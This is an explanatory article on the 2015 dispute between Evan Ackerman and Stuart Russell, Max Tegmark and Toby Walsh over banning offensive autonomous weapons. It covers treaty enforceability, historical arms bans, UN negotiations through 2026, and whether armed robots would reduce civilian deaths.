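# Evan Ackerman versus Russell, Tegmark and Walsh on banning autonomous weapons (2015)

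## The open letter, Ackerman's article and the reply

An autonomous weapon, which newspapers and campaigners usually call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. On 28 July 2015, a group of artificial intelligence researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Within two days, the robotics journalist Evan Ackerman argued against a ban in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. Three of the people behind the letter, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, replied in the same magazine by 5 August. The two sides disagreed about whether a ban could work, whether armed robots would spare civilians, and whether it makes sense to restrict a technology when people choose how to use it.

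### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats had taken up autonomous weapons before the researchers wrote their open letter. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations treaty under which states regulate arms they consider overly harmful; Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* gives incendiary devices and blinding lasers as examples. Its member states put autonomous weapons on their agenda at the end of 2013 and have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, the political scientist Sauer (2016) called the CCW the main venue for the debate and counted three informal meetings of experts up to October 2016.

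Russell spoke at the second of those meetings, in April 2015, to delegates from more than 90 countries. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), he told them that AI researchers were beginning to see the prospect of autonomous weapons as damaging to their field's reputation, and that several professional associations were moving toward votes on the matter. The letter followed three months later and included the same concern about reputation.

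### What the letter argues

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is four paragraphs long and begins by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, that searches for and kills people who meet criteria fixed in advance. The definition excludes cruise missiles, and also remotely piloted drones, for which a human makes every targeting decision. A weapon that selects the particular victim itself therefore counts as autonomous even if a person wrote the criteria and launched it.

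The signatories held that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his account of the campaign in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell later wrote that by 2015 all the component technologies already existed and would not be difficult to put together.

The signatories grant that people have argued both for and against these weapons, and they give an example of each. Replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns the machines; for that very reason it also makes going to war an easier decision. They don't try to settle which effect is larger. The key question for them is whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent one, and they reason about it roughly as follows:

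1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
2. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply.
3. Weapons that are cheap and everywhere will reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
4. Such buyers would find them ideal for assassinations, for destabilising nations, for subduing populations and for killing the members of one ethnic group selectively.

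This is why the letter calls autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", its best-known phrase, after the Soviet assault rifle. The argument depends heavily on its first step, which the letter does not defend, presumably because the signatories expected readers to think of the Cold War. None of the four steps depends on robots shooting less accurately than soldiers or being worse at recognizing civilians. A weapon that identified its victims without error would be even more useful to a warlord bent on ethnic cleansing.

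In the third paragraph, the signatories wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons. Nor do they want others to tarnish the field by doing so and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI, the signatories wrote. They compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

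The signatories end by asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Each qualifier narrows the request. "Offensive" leaves room for defensive systems, though the signatories never say how to distinguish the two. In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, published in The Conversation, a critic read the letter more broadly, in effect as a call for AI and robotics researchers to give up all work on autonomous weapons.

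"Meaningful human control", the open letter's central term, is the standard that a person must exercise real judgment over the use of force. Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. States have never agreed precisely what it requires, and in 2015 research on that question had barely begun. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reported that on 1 July, four weeks before the letter, the institute, which hosts the letter, had approved $104,000 for Article 36 and the scholar Heather Roff to study autonomous weapons for a year, including what counts as autonomy and as meaningful control. The money came from a donation by Elon Musk, who signed the letter.

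### Who signed, and who wrote

Russell and Walsh announced the letter at a press conference during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Walsh was then a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute hosts the letter and verifies the signatures.

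Figures for the number of signatories differ a good deal, mostly because people kept signing:

| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Other endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 |
| Later count | 2,981 | 17,190 |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | over 17,000 |

The first row comes from Tegmark (2015), *Open letter on AI weapons*. The other two come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and an update from the same campaign. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed a total of 34,378, without the split. Its page is dated 9 February 2016, but the letter came out more than six months earlier.

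The number of researchers who signed matters more than the total number of signatures, since the appeal rests on what people who could build the weapons think of them. Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. The press gave more attention to the celebrities. Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, compiled 1,821 articles for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015), and many of the headlines name Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The earliest reports on the letter date from 27 July, a day before it was formally presented.

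### Ackerman's two articles

Ackerman, Spectrum's robotics editor, had made much of his case before. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report urging states to ban armed autonomous robots by treaty before anyone deployed them. About a week later Ackerman called this a mistake in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. He first objected to the name "killer robot", calling it "an intentionally deceptive term" because it credits a machine with a sinister motive, when robots have no motives, only programs that people write. He conceded that a robot let loose with instructions to attack random people would be dangerous, but argued that the dangerous part would be the human who gave the instructions.

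Ackerman also disputed a claim by Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, that no machine could tell a little girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. Ackerman expected robots to surpass humans at this soon, because a robot can combine data from cameras, infrared, radar and other robots. Its programmers could have it hold fire whenever identification remained uncertain. He had no doubt accidents would happen, but thought engineers could correct a mistake in one robot and then in all the others.

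Ackerman was further reassured by a Pentagon directive from the week before, which he said meant that military robots would never operate without a human in the loop. The passage he quoted requires only that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, much as the researchers' letter leaves "meaningful" undefined. Ackerman attributed his disagreement with Human Rights Watch to temperament, describing the group as pessimistic about robotics and himself as optimistic.

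When the researchers' letter appeared, Ackerman (2015), in *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, brought the same optimism to bear on it. Robohub, a robotics news site, listed the article on 30 July. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* and Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* both quote it at length, and between them they preserve these arguments:

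- A ban will not keep armed robots from existing, because buyers of commercial drones want the same endurance, autonomy and payload that an army wants.
- Since the weapons are coming anyway, the real need is for a way to make them ethical.
- Robots will become as good as humans or better at identifying enemy combatants, because their sensors can check the conditions in the rules of engagement, a military's instructions on when its forces may use force.
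- If armed robots could reduce casualties, there may be a duty to develop them, just as it would be sensible to ride in a self-driving car only 5 percent safer than one's own driving.
- Autonomous weapons may make it easier to decide to use force, but so did the first thrown rock, and missiles have already set the bar very low.
- To blame technology for human decisions is "at best counterproductive and at worst nonsensical", and a ban would not touch people's willingness to do evil.

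Ackerman used the argument about identifying combatants to challenge what he called the letter's most significant assumption, that armed robots are inherently more likely than armed humans to cause unintended death and destruction. The signatories had not written that. He added that he would gladly sign a letter against robots killing people, but he wanted "a reasoned discussion" about the potential value of armed robots instead of a ban.

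A Gizmodo writer who had signed the letter replied that same week that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control" and considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming, with humans still effectively in the loop. The first part of this criticism is fair, but the claim about humans in the loop is hard to reconcile with the passages the writer quotes, in which the robot makes the identification and checks for itself whether force is justified.

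### The reply, and a second reply with the same title

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh called their reply "Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons: A Response". It was online by 5 August 2015, because a Georgia Tech notice of that date links to it. The notice, *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), announces an article that the roboticist Ronald Arkin had written for Spectrum. Arkin, who was not averse to a ban but thought it premature, attached the link to the words "calling for an outright ban on this technology", a broader description than the letter's wording supports.

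Gizmodo and Vice quoted Ackerman but not the reply. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had already stated their position on each of his points in the open letter they helped to launch, and the positions given here come from that letter, not the reply. On the futility of bans, they held that international agreements had successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons. On commercial drones, they were asking states to ban only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would not affect delivery drones. On casualties, they thought AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, "without creating new tools for killing people". They considered the lower threshold for going to war a drawback of autonomous weapons, but did not discuss whether earlier weapons had already lowered it. On whether people or technology are to blame, they named the people they feared, including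 terrorists and dictators, and wanted to stop the arms race that would supply them.

In August 2015, the philosopher Jai Galliott urged the world to welcome autonomous weapons, and Walsh replied on his own in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation. Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous", and Russell, Tegmark and Walsh responded to him on KurzweilAI, a technology website, on 10 August.

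The responses to Ackerman and Wallace are easy to confuse because they have the same three authors and the same title, "Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons". The Spectrum text is the one to quote as the reply to Ackerman, since the KurzweilAI text answers Wallace's arguments. The date is not a sure way to tell them apart, because Tegmark (2015) says in *Wallace defends AI weapons* that he had "just" written the response to Wallace, but the Future of Life Institute's site dates that notice 12 October.

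## Whether a ban could stop the weapons being built

Ackerman thought a ban was futile for two reasons. He expected armed autonomous robots to arrive whatever diplomats did, because the parts are cheap and civilian customers pay for the same improvements that an army wants. He also thought that no agreement could prevent it. *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (Kerr, 2015) quotes him as writing that "no letter, UN declaration, or even a formal ban ratified by multiple nations" would prevent people from being able to build such robots. These reasons are separate, because a reader could accept that the technology is coming and still expect a treaty to keep most armies from fielding it.

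The argument that autonomous weapons are inevitable rests on small drones. In passages Vice reprinted, Ackerman guessed that small commercial quadcopters might already be as advanced as military ones, and far cheaper. Nobody would stop the research, he wrote, "because everybody wants delivery drones". Patrick Lin, who directs a group on ethics and emerging sciences at California Polytechnic State University, had some sympathy for a ban but shared this worry, telling Gizmodo that armies could co-opt any AI research, from self-driving cars to smarter chatbots.

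The people behind the letter hardly disputed this. In *Why we should ban killer robots*, Walsh (2015) conceded, "We won't be able to uninvent the technology." But they disputed that this made a treaty useless. Ackerman's sentence is about what people are able to build, and taken literally it is true of almost every weapon that states have prohibited. Competent chemists can still make poison gas, for example. If the ability to build a weapon were enough to make a ban useless, almost every existing ban would be useless. Ackerman therefore needs a reason why autonomous weapons are harder to prohibit than poison gas, and he offers the commercial drone market.

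### When refraining pays

An invented example shows what delivery drones have to do with treaties. The numbers are an illustration and measure nothing real. Two rival states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons, and the table gives the payoff to state A, then to state B:

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer the outcome where neither builds (3 each) to the one where both do (1 each). But building gets A 4 rather than 3 if B refrains, and 1 rather than 0 if B builds. Building is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the arms race that the signatories feared.

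Under a treaty, a state that builds has a probability *p* of being detected and, if detected, suffers a penalty *F*, such as sanctions or lost allies. This lowers the average payoff from building by *pF*. If its rival refrains, A gets 4 − *pF* from building and 3 from refraining. If its rival builds, A gets 1 − *pF* from building and 0 from refraining. In both cases, refraining does at least as well as building once *pF* reaches 1. A penalty of 4 is enough if others detect one violation in four. If they detect only one in twenty, the penalty has to be 20, five times the best payoff in the table.

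Ackerman's point about commercial drones amounts to a claim that *p* is low. A remotely piloted quadcopter and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which satellites cannot photograph and an army can change after an inspection. A factory that makes delivery drones would not look suspicious, since most of its work is civilian.

The letter's signatories, however, were mainly worried about mass production by military powers, where *p* is probably higher. An army that wants a million autonomous drones must also buy explosives for them, test them, train units to use them and write orders about when to launch them. Some of the many people involved may reveal the programme. Simpson, a former Royal Marine who teaches philosophy and public policy at Oxford, made much the same distinction in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, although he preferred arms control to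 a ban that Western countries would impose on themselves. He thought a ban might plausibly hold for sophisticated systems, which have few makers and visible industries and test programmes, but found it "deeply implausible" for weapons that people can build in a basement.

Simpson's distinction both helps and hurts the letter's case, because the letter's own example is a quadcopter. A programme to mass-produce quadcopters is easier to spot than a single quadcopter, but harder to spot than a fleet of autonomous submarines. Russell has speculated in Issues in Science and Technology that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million small lethal drones. If so, a state could hide the finished stockpile even if it had trouble hiding the work of making it.

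The example makes two assumptions that matter for the historical record. It fixes the gain from building at 1, but some weapons are far more useful than others. If the gain is *g*, a state has reason to refrain only when *pF* is at least *g*, so a treaty strong enough to stop a marginal weapon may fail to stop a decisive one. The example also assumes that both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. A state that expects to win the race may not, in which case it will not sign.

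### How earlier bans have fared

In two 2015 articles, an August reply to Galliott and an October piece for a general audience, Walsh answered the objection that a ban would be futile. His favourite precedent was the ban on blinding lasers, which he dates to 1998. He wrote in The Conversation that China and the United States had both developed such lasers before the ban, but that nobody was using them in Syria or on any other battlefield and no arms company would sell one. Just before the letter's launch, he had already cited the laser ban as a model, telling Communications of the ACM that "a similar result with lethal autonomous weapons would be great".

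Walsh's other main example was the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. He put the number of mines destroyed since then at 46 million in August and 40 million in October. On either figure, states gave up a weapon they already had, which counters the view that a ban must come before the weapon. Walsh admitted that some states had broken or never ratified the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, but he claimed that stigma had limited the use of these weapons anyway. In terms of the earlier example, Walsh mostly argues that *F* is high, while Ackerman argues that *p* is low, and both could be right.

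How much the earlier bans prove depends on how closely the banned weapons resemble autonomous ones. Blinding lasers seem a weak comparison. Armies have other ways of disabling an enemy soldier, so even a modest stigma would outweigh the little they gave up. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since they too come out of civilian science. Russell recounts that American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. Richard Nixon concluded that they would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969, and an international convention followed.

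Walsh counts the Biological Weapons Convention as a great success, and few states have openly kept biological weapons since. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of two decades. The convention has no inspection system, and a laboratory that grows pathogens for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Ackerman's argument would lead us to expect this sort of cheating, but the history also counts against his conclusion, because the ban has still left the world with far fewer germ weapons than an open race would have.

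A 2017 analysis in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, lists the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed among the largely successful prohibitions. Militaries have also held back from some weapons, such as neutron bombs and sawback bayonets, without a formal treaty. The failures include a 12th-century papal ban on crossbows and early 20th-century attempts to regulate submarines and aircraft. All three were extremely useful in war, and autonomous weapons look more like them than like the sawback bayonet. The analyst noted that even the successful bans have been violated, naming Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad, who both used chemical weapons.

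Walsh's landmine example has weakened since then. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty, and all five departures had taken effect by late February 2026. These countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia never joined either treaty. They had given up the weapons while a neighbour built them, which is the 0 in the table, and they stopped accepting this once they feared an invasion. The departures don't show that the Ottawa Treaty was useless, since the mines that states destroyed are still gone. But they suggest that stigma restrains states best in peacetime, and that a ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same countries in the same position.

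### A ban as a moral judgment

Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who signed the letter, called Ackerman a careful thinker and agreed that a ban would not stop people from building armed robots, but he thought the argument about effectiveness missed the point. He argued that it is wrong for either side in a war to let a machine decide who lives and who dies, and that a ban puts this judgment on record. He cited Charles Gonthier, a justice of the Supreme Court of Canada, who had written in another context that it is wrong to give up on a prohibition just because technology has made it hard to enforce.

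This is a good reply to someone who thinks a ban is pointless because people will break it. Laws against murder do not prevent every murder, and the Vice writer noted that futility "isn't really an argument against a ban".

It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks a ban would do harm. The analyst in The Cipher Brief warned that a ban could constrain law-abiding countries while others cheat, and Simpson held that a self-imposed ban is justified only if rivals can be made to keep it too. But Simpson was assuming that autonomous weapons are not wrong in themselves, unlike bullets designed to cause needless suffering. Kerr thinks they are wrong in themselves. *p* and *F* matter a great deal if Kerr is mistaken, but if he is right, a state should refrain from building the weapons even when its rival builds them, and the payoffs in the table should not decide the matter.

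### Telling offensive from defensive

A state can only comply with a ban, and others can only detect a breach, if everyone knows what the ban covers. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive" weapons. Galliott objected that navies already used autonomous guns such as the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Walsh pointed to the word "offensive" and replied that he had nothing against defensive weapons. He later added that nobody has time to consult a human when a supersonic missile is approaching.

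His example of an offensive weapon, the Samsung SGR-A1, is much less clear. It is a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. According to Walsh, it has an automatic mode in which it can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously surrender. A gun that guards a border and fires at people who cross it is defensive in the ordinary sense. It differs from the Phalanx because it shoots at people. Russell later made the same distinction, excluding antimissile systems from his concern because "their targets are missiles and not humans".

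That is a better line, but Simpson had already raised a problem with it. He expected that the only defence against a swarm of small armed drones would be another swarm, and that whether the defending swarm's software looks for machines or for people is "a matter of detail". A state could therefore build the swarm legally and change its targets later. The objection seems right about small drones but much less persuasive about the Phalanx, since a ship's missile defences are unlikely to be used against people in a city.

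The exemption may also have been partly political. A researcher who declined to sign, writing in The Conversation, suspected that campaigners had made it because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several Gulf states had spent billions on systems such as the Phalanx and the Patriot missile and would never support banning them. The wording was even vaguer by August 2017, when more than 100 heads of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about the dangers of autonomous weapons and asked it to "find a way to protect us" without calling for a ban.

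In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house to look for a compromise. According to Russell, the group considered requiring a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small weapons meant for killing people. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. States still observe it, at least approximately. A drone's weight is also much easier for an inspector to check than whether the drone is offensive.

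The compromise would also require little of the major powers, who could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. But Simpson thought a ban was least likely to hold for the weapons the compromise would prohibit, and might work for those it would allow. Russell considered the idea better than nothing, though he expected a black market and constant pressure from manufacturers to make the permitted weapons smaller.

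### What states have fielded

The signatories correctly expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer with ties to the government unveiled the Kargu, a drone that hunts for a target and explodes on it. The later Kargu-2 is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. Russell cites a 2021 UN report as evidence that Kargus autonomously attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, despite a UN arms embargo.

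Yet Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, reported for the Associated Press that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed that anyone had used an autonomous weapon on a battlefield. The phrase Russell quotes from the UN report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", does not make clear whether a person had picked the targets. This uncertainty is perhaps the best evidence for Ackerman's side. If outsiders cannot establish years after an attack whether a drone selected its own targets, a treaty that depends on knowing this will be hard to enforce.

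The pressure to automate is greatest in Ukraine. Both armies fly small drones whose software can steer the last stretch to a target after jamming has cut off the pilot. Since the pilot has already picked the target, these are not autonomous weapons as the letter defines them, but a software update might be enough to make them so. Keaten reported that Ukraine's ground robots have mostly carried supplies and evacuated people. Kyiv wants to arm more of them to relieve its outnumbered infantry, but has had limited results so far.

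*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, November 2026) reports activists' view that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. Ackerman's prediction that the robots would exist has therefore come true, but the mass spread of cheap weapons that the signatories feared has not yet happened. No treaty prevented it, so the delay can't be credited to a ban.

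### The negotiations to 2026

Ackerman predicted that even a widely ratified ban would fail. This has not been tested, because no such ban exists. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block an agreement. Its members did agree on guiding principles in 2019, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Two years later the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and Russell wrote that the United States and Russia had together prevented any discussion of binding rules. He suspected that the United States and Britain were opposed because they wanted to stay militarily superior to any enemy that develops such weapons. If so, they expect to do well in an arms race, and better inspections would not change their minds.

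No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. But the resolution was easy to support because it only expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states.

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed a joint appeal for binding rules that they had first made three years earlier. They asked for a mix of prohibitions and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, and called the CCW's November conference the clearest path available.

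That conference produced very little. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report on the last day. On 21 November states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target, but did not settle what it should contain or whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, though she granted that others might view it less favourably.

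Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did with the Ottawa Treaty in the 1990s. Most countries would probably join, but the states with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't. The departures from the Ottawa Treaty show that members can abandon a ban when their most dangerous neighbour hasn't joined it.

Companies can refuse to supply autonomous weapons without waiting for a ban. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate the decision to kill to machines, and pledged that his company would never do so. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic clashed openly with the US Department of War because it would not let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Walsh had attributed the disappearance of blinding lasers partly to arms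 companies that stayed away from them, so restraint by suppliers can matter. But a treaty supported those companies' restraint, and no government was pressing them to sell. Anthropic's refusal covers only its own models, and the department can buy from another company.

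## Whether armed robots would reduce civilian deaths

Ackerman thought armed robots were coming regardless of what diplomats did, so he saw their behavior as the open question. In the passage Gizmodo reprinted, he did not say whether armed robots were currently more likely than armed humans to cause unintended deaths, but he was confident that they would not be in the future, perhaps the very near future.

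Ackerman argued that a machine can check the conditions in the rules of engagement, such as whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointed at the robot, and whether the target has fired and hit the robot. Existing sensors could detect all of this, he wrote. A robot built this way would fire only if those conditions justified it. In 2012, Ackerman had also written that robots don't get tired, stressed or emotional, and that darkness, smoke or the destruction of the robot next to them would make little difference to their judgment.

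Ackerman's argument does not require a perfect robot. He made the comparison with a self-driving car that is only 5 percent safer than its owner. He thought both self-driving cars and armed robots might well improve on humans by much more than that, and that this potential might create a duty to develop armed robots.

Ackerman asks only that robots be better than people, which seems reasonable. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and a rule that only flawless systems may fight would disqualify every army. A blogger who sided with Ackerman in *Banning Autonomous Weapons Is Foolish* (2015) asked whether conventional weapons can tell civilians from combatants. A rifle can't, but the person aiming it can, so the fair comparison is between a robot and a soldier with a rifle.

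The comparison with self-driving cars has limits. Carmakers and passengers both want to avoid collisions, and hardly anyone on the road tries to fool the cameras, but an enemy will try to fool an armed robot, for instance by dressing fighters as civilians. Carmakers can also count crashes per million miles, whereas armies and their critics rarely agree on how many civilians an attack killed. The people most at risk from an armed robot's mistakes would be civilians in another country, who have no say in whether 5 percent is good enough.

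### What a robot would have to recognise

Under the law of war, the rule of distinction lets forces aim attacks at combatants and military objects, but never at civilians. Ackerman's questions cover only part of this rule because they are mostly about self-defence. They suit a soldier at a checkpoint who must decide whether to shoot at someone threatening. The open letter concerns offensive weapons, and attackers don't wait for the enemy to take aim. They may lawfully attack enemy soldiers who are asleep or unloading a truck. A robot limited to Ackerman's checks would be safe but of little use to an army, because it would hold its fire in most attacks. A more useful robot would need rules that are harder to check.

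Whether someone is carrying a weapon is also a poor guide to whether a soldier may attack them. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard livestock, while a drone pilot, one of the most dangerous people on a battlefield today, may hold only a controller. Fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them even if a rifle is within reach. To apply this rule, a robot would have to recognise that a man waving a shirt is surrendering, or work out why a wounded man is crawling toward a gun.

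Russell (2022) recalls that when Human Rights Watch first asked for his support, in February 2013, it raised the possibility of killer robots accidentally targeting children playing with toy guns. This case is harder than Sharkey's example of a girl with an ice cream. Radar may well tell metal from ice cream, but a toy gun can look just like a real one, and the child may point it straight at the robot. A person would notice the child's age and the friends laughing nearby. Police officers have still shot children over toy guns, so a robot could make some mistakes and do better than people, but it would need to do much more than detect weapons.

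Some critics conclude that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller (2023) challenges this in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. "Never" seems rash, given how much better software has become at interpreting images since 2015. Walsh was more careful in 2015, writing that the robots of the day could not make the distinctions the law requires and that it would take many decades to work out how to build ethical ones.

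Walsh also mentioned proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule may be harder to automate than distinction. Sensors can help estimate how many civilians are near a bridge, but the military value of destroying it today depends on the commander's plans.

Even an accurate robot could kill many civilians where civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose 1,000 fighters are hiding among 99,000 civilians, and a robot classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It would identify 990 fighters but also mistake 990 civilians for fighters, so half the people it would attack are civilians.

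Ackerman's instruction to hold fire when unsure helps here. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the error among civilians to 0.1 percent, but the robot then finds only 800 of the fighters. It would flag 99 civilians, about 11 percent of everyone it flags. But 190 more fighters would get away, and the army that has to face them also chooses the setting.

### Arkin's more cautious version

In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thought a ban premature, called humanity's ethical record on the battlefield dismal. He listed possible reasons why war crimes persist, including revenge after heavy losses, derogatory names for the enemy, inexperienced troops, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

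Arkin argued that robots might do better than human soldiers, partly because they don't need to protect themselves. A soldier who waits to be certain may be killed, which is a reason to shoot first. A commander can risk losing a robot and can therefore have it wait. This is Arkin's best point, and it improves on Ackerman's checks, since whether someone is aiming at a robot matters much less if the robot can be replaced. Arkin also expected robots to combine more information than a person could before firing, and to act without anger. In units that mixed robots and soldiers, the robots could record and report violations, and their presence alone might deter some.

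Not all of these benefits require a robot that selects its own targets. An unarmed robot can report a war crime, for example. The writer in Vice suggested that AI able to tell civilians from combatants could advise human soldiers instead, but added that this works only if the soldiers and programmers care about sparing civilians. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a ban would prevent useful safeguards, such as sensors that suspend an attack when they detect civilians. But software that can only call off an attack leaves the choice of target to a person, so the ban that the researchers requested would not affect it.

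Some of the causes on Arkin's list also lie with commanders. A robot has no desire for revenge, but a commander who wants a high body count could get one more easily from robots than from reluctant conscripts. In its message to Russell, Human Rights Watch called compassion "an important check on the killing of civilians". Replacing soldiers with robots would remove both the anger that has led some soldiers to massacre people and the pity that has led others to refuse.

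Arkin acknowledged that engineers had yet to solve two "profound technological challenges", telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are *hors de combat*. He expected ethical robots to take considerable time and effort, and proposed them for wars between states rather than the counterinsurgencies typical of the time. Wallach writes in *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots* that Arkin would limit such weapons to tightly constrained settings with human oversight. Weapons limited in this way would be very different from a quadcopter that searches a city for people to kill, and might even satisfy a loose interpretation of meaningful human control.

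Arkin disagreed with the campaigners largely about timing. He told them they would do better to call for a moratorium, and he wanted research to establish first whether robots could protect civilians. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had gone further in 2013. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knew what benefits it might offer. But the research needed to test such a robot would also develop most of the technology needed to build one, so armies would have more to lose from a ban by the time the results were in.

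A column in Communications of the ACM granted that Arkin might be right technically but doubted that this would matter much, since military designers mainly try to make weapons more lethal and treat protecting civilians as a minor goal at best. This may be too pessimistic. Armies wanted guided bombs because they needed fewer of them to destroy a target, but those bombs also spared civilians whom area bombing would have killed.

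### Fewer deaths per attack, but more attacks

In 2015 Tegmark dismissed the idea of ethical autonomous weapons as a red herring. In their humanitarian argument for such weapons, Ackerman and Arkin compare a robot with a soldier in the same situation. We can infer from this comparison how many civilians would die only if armies used robots in the same wars as soldiers, equally often and under the same rules.

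Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and kill an average of 0.20 civilians per attack, or 200 in total. Robots with a 5 percent lower rate would kill 0.19 per attack, or 190 over the same number of attacks. But if the robots carried out more than about 1,053 attacks (200 divided by 0.19), they would kill more civilians than the soldiers.

If robots reduce civilian deaths per attack by a fraction *s*, the number of attacks can grow by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) before total deaths return to their original level. For a 5 percent reduction, that is one extra attack for every 19. Robots that halved the rate would break even if attacks doubled, and robots that cut it by nine-tenths would break even if attacks rose tenfold. A modest safety advantage is enough for a car, but a small increase in attacks could cancel it in a weapon. With a very large advantage, total deaths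 could still be lower even after a large increase in fighting.

Armed robots could raise or lower the number of attacks. Accurate robots might need fewer attempts to destroy a target, but armies might also attack more often, because robots are cheap, need no rest and can attack in places where a commander would not risk soldiers. The rate of 0.20 could also change, because it depends on the rules a commander sets. An army that trusts its robots might allow attacks in crowded streets that it would have forbidden to its infantry.

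### The threshold for war

The open letter warned that machines make it easier to go to war, which is one reason to expect more attacks. Ackerman replied that thrown rocks and missiles had already made it easier, and that if robots lower the bar further, "it's a pretty low bar as is".

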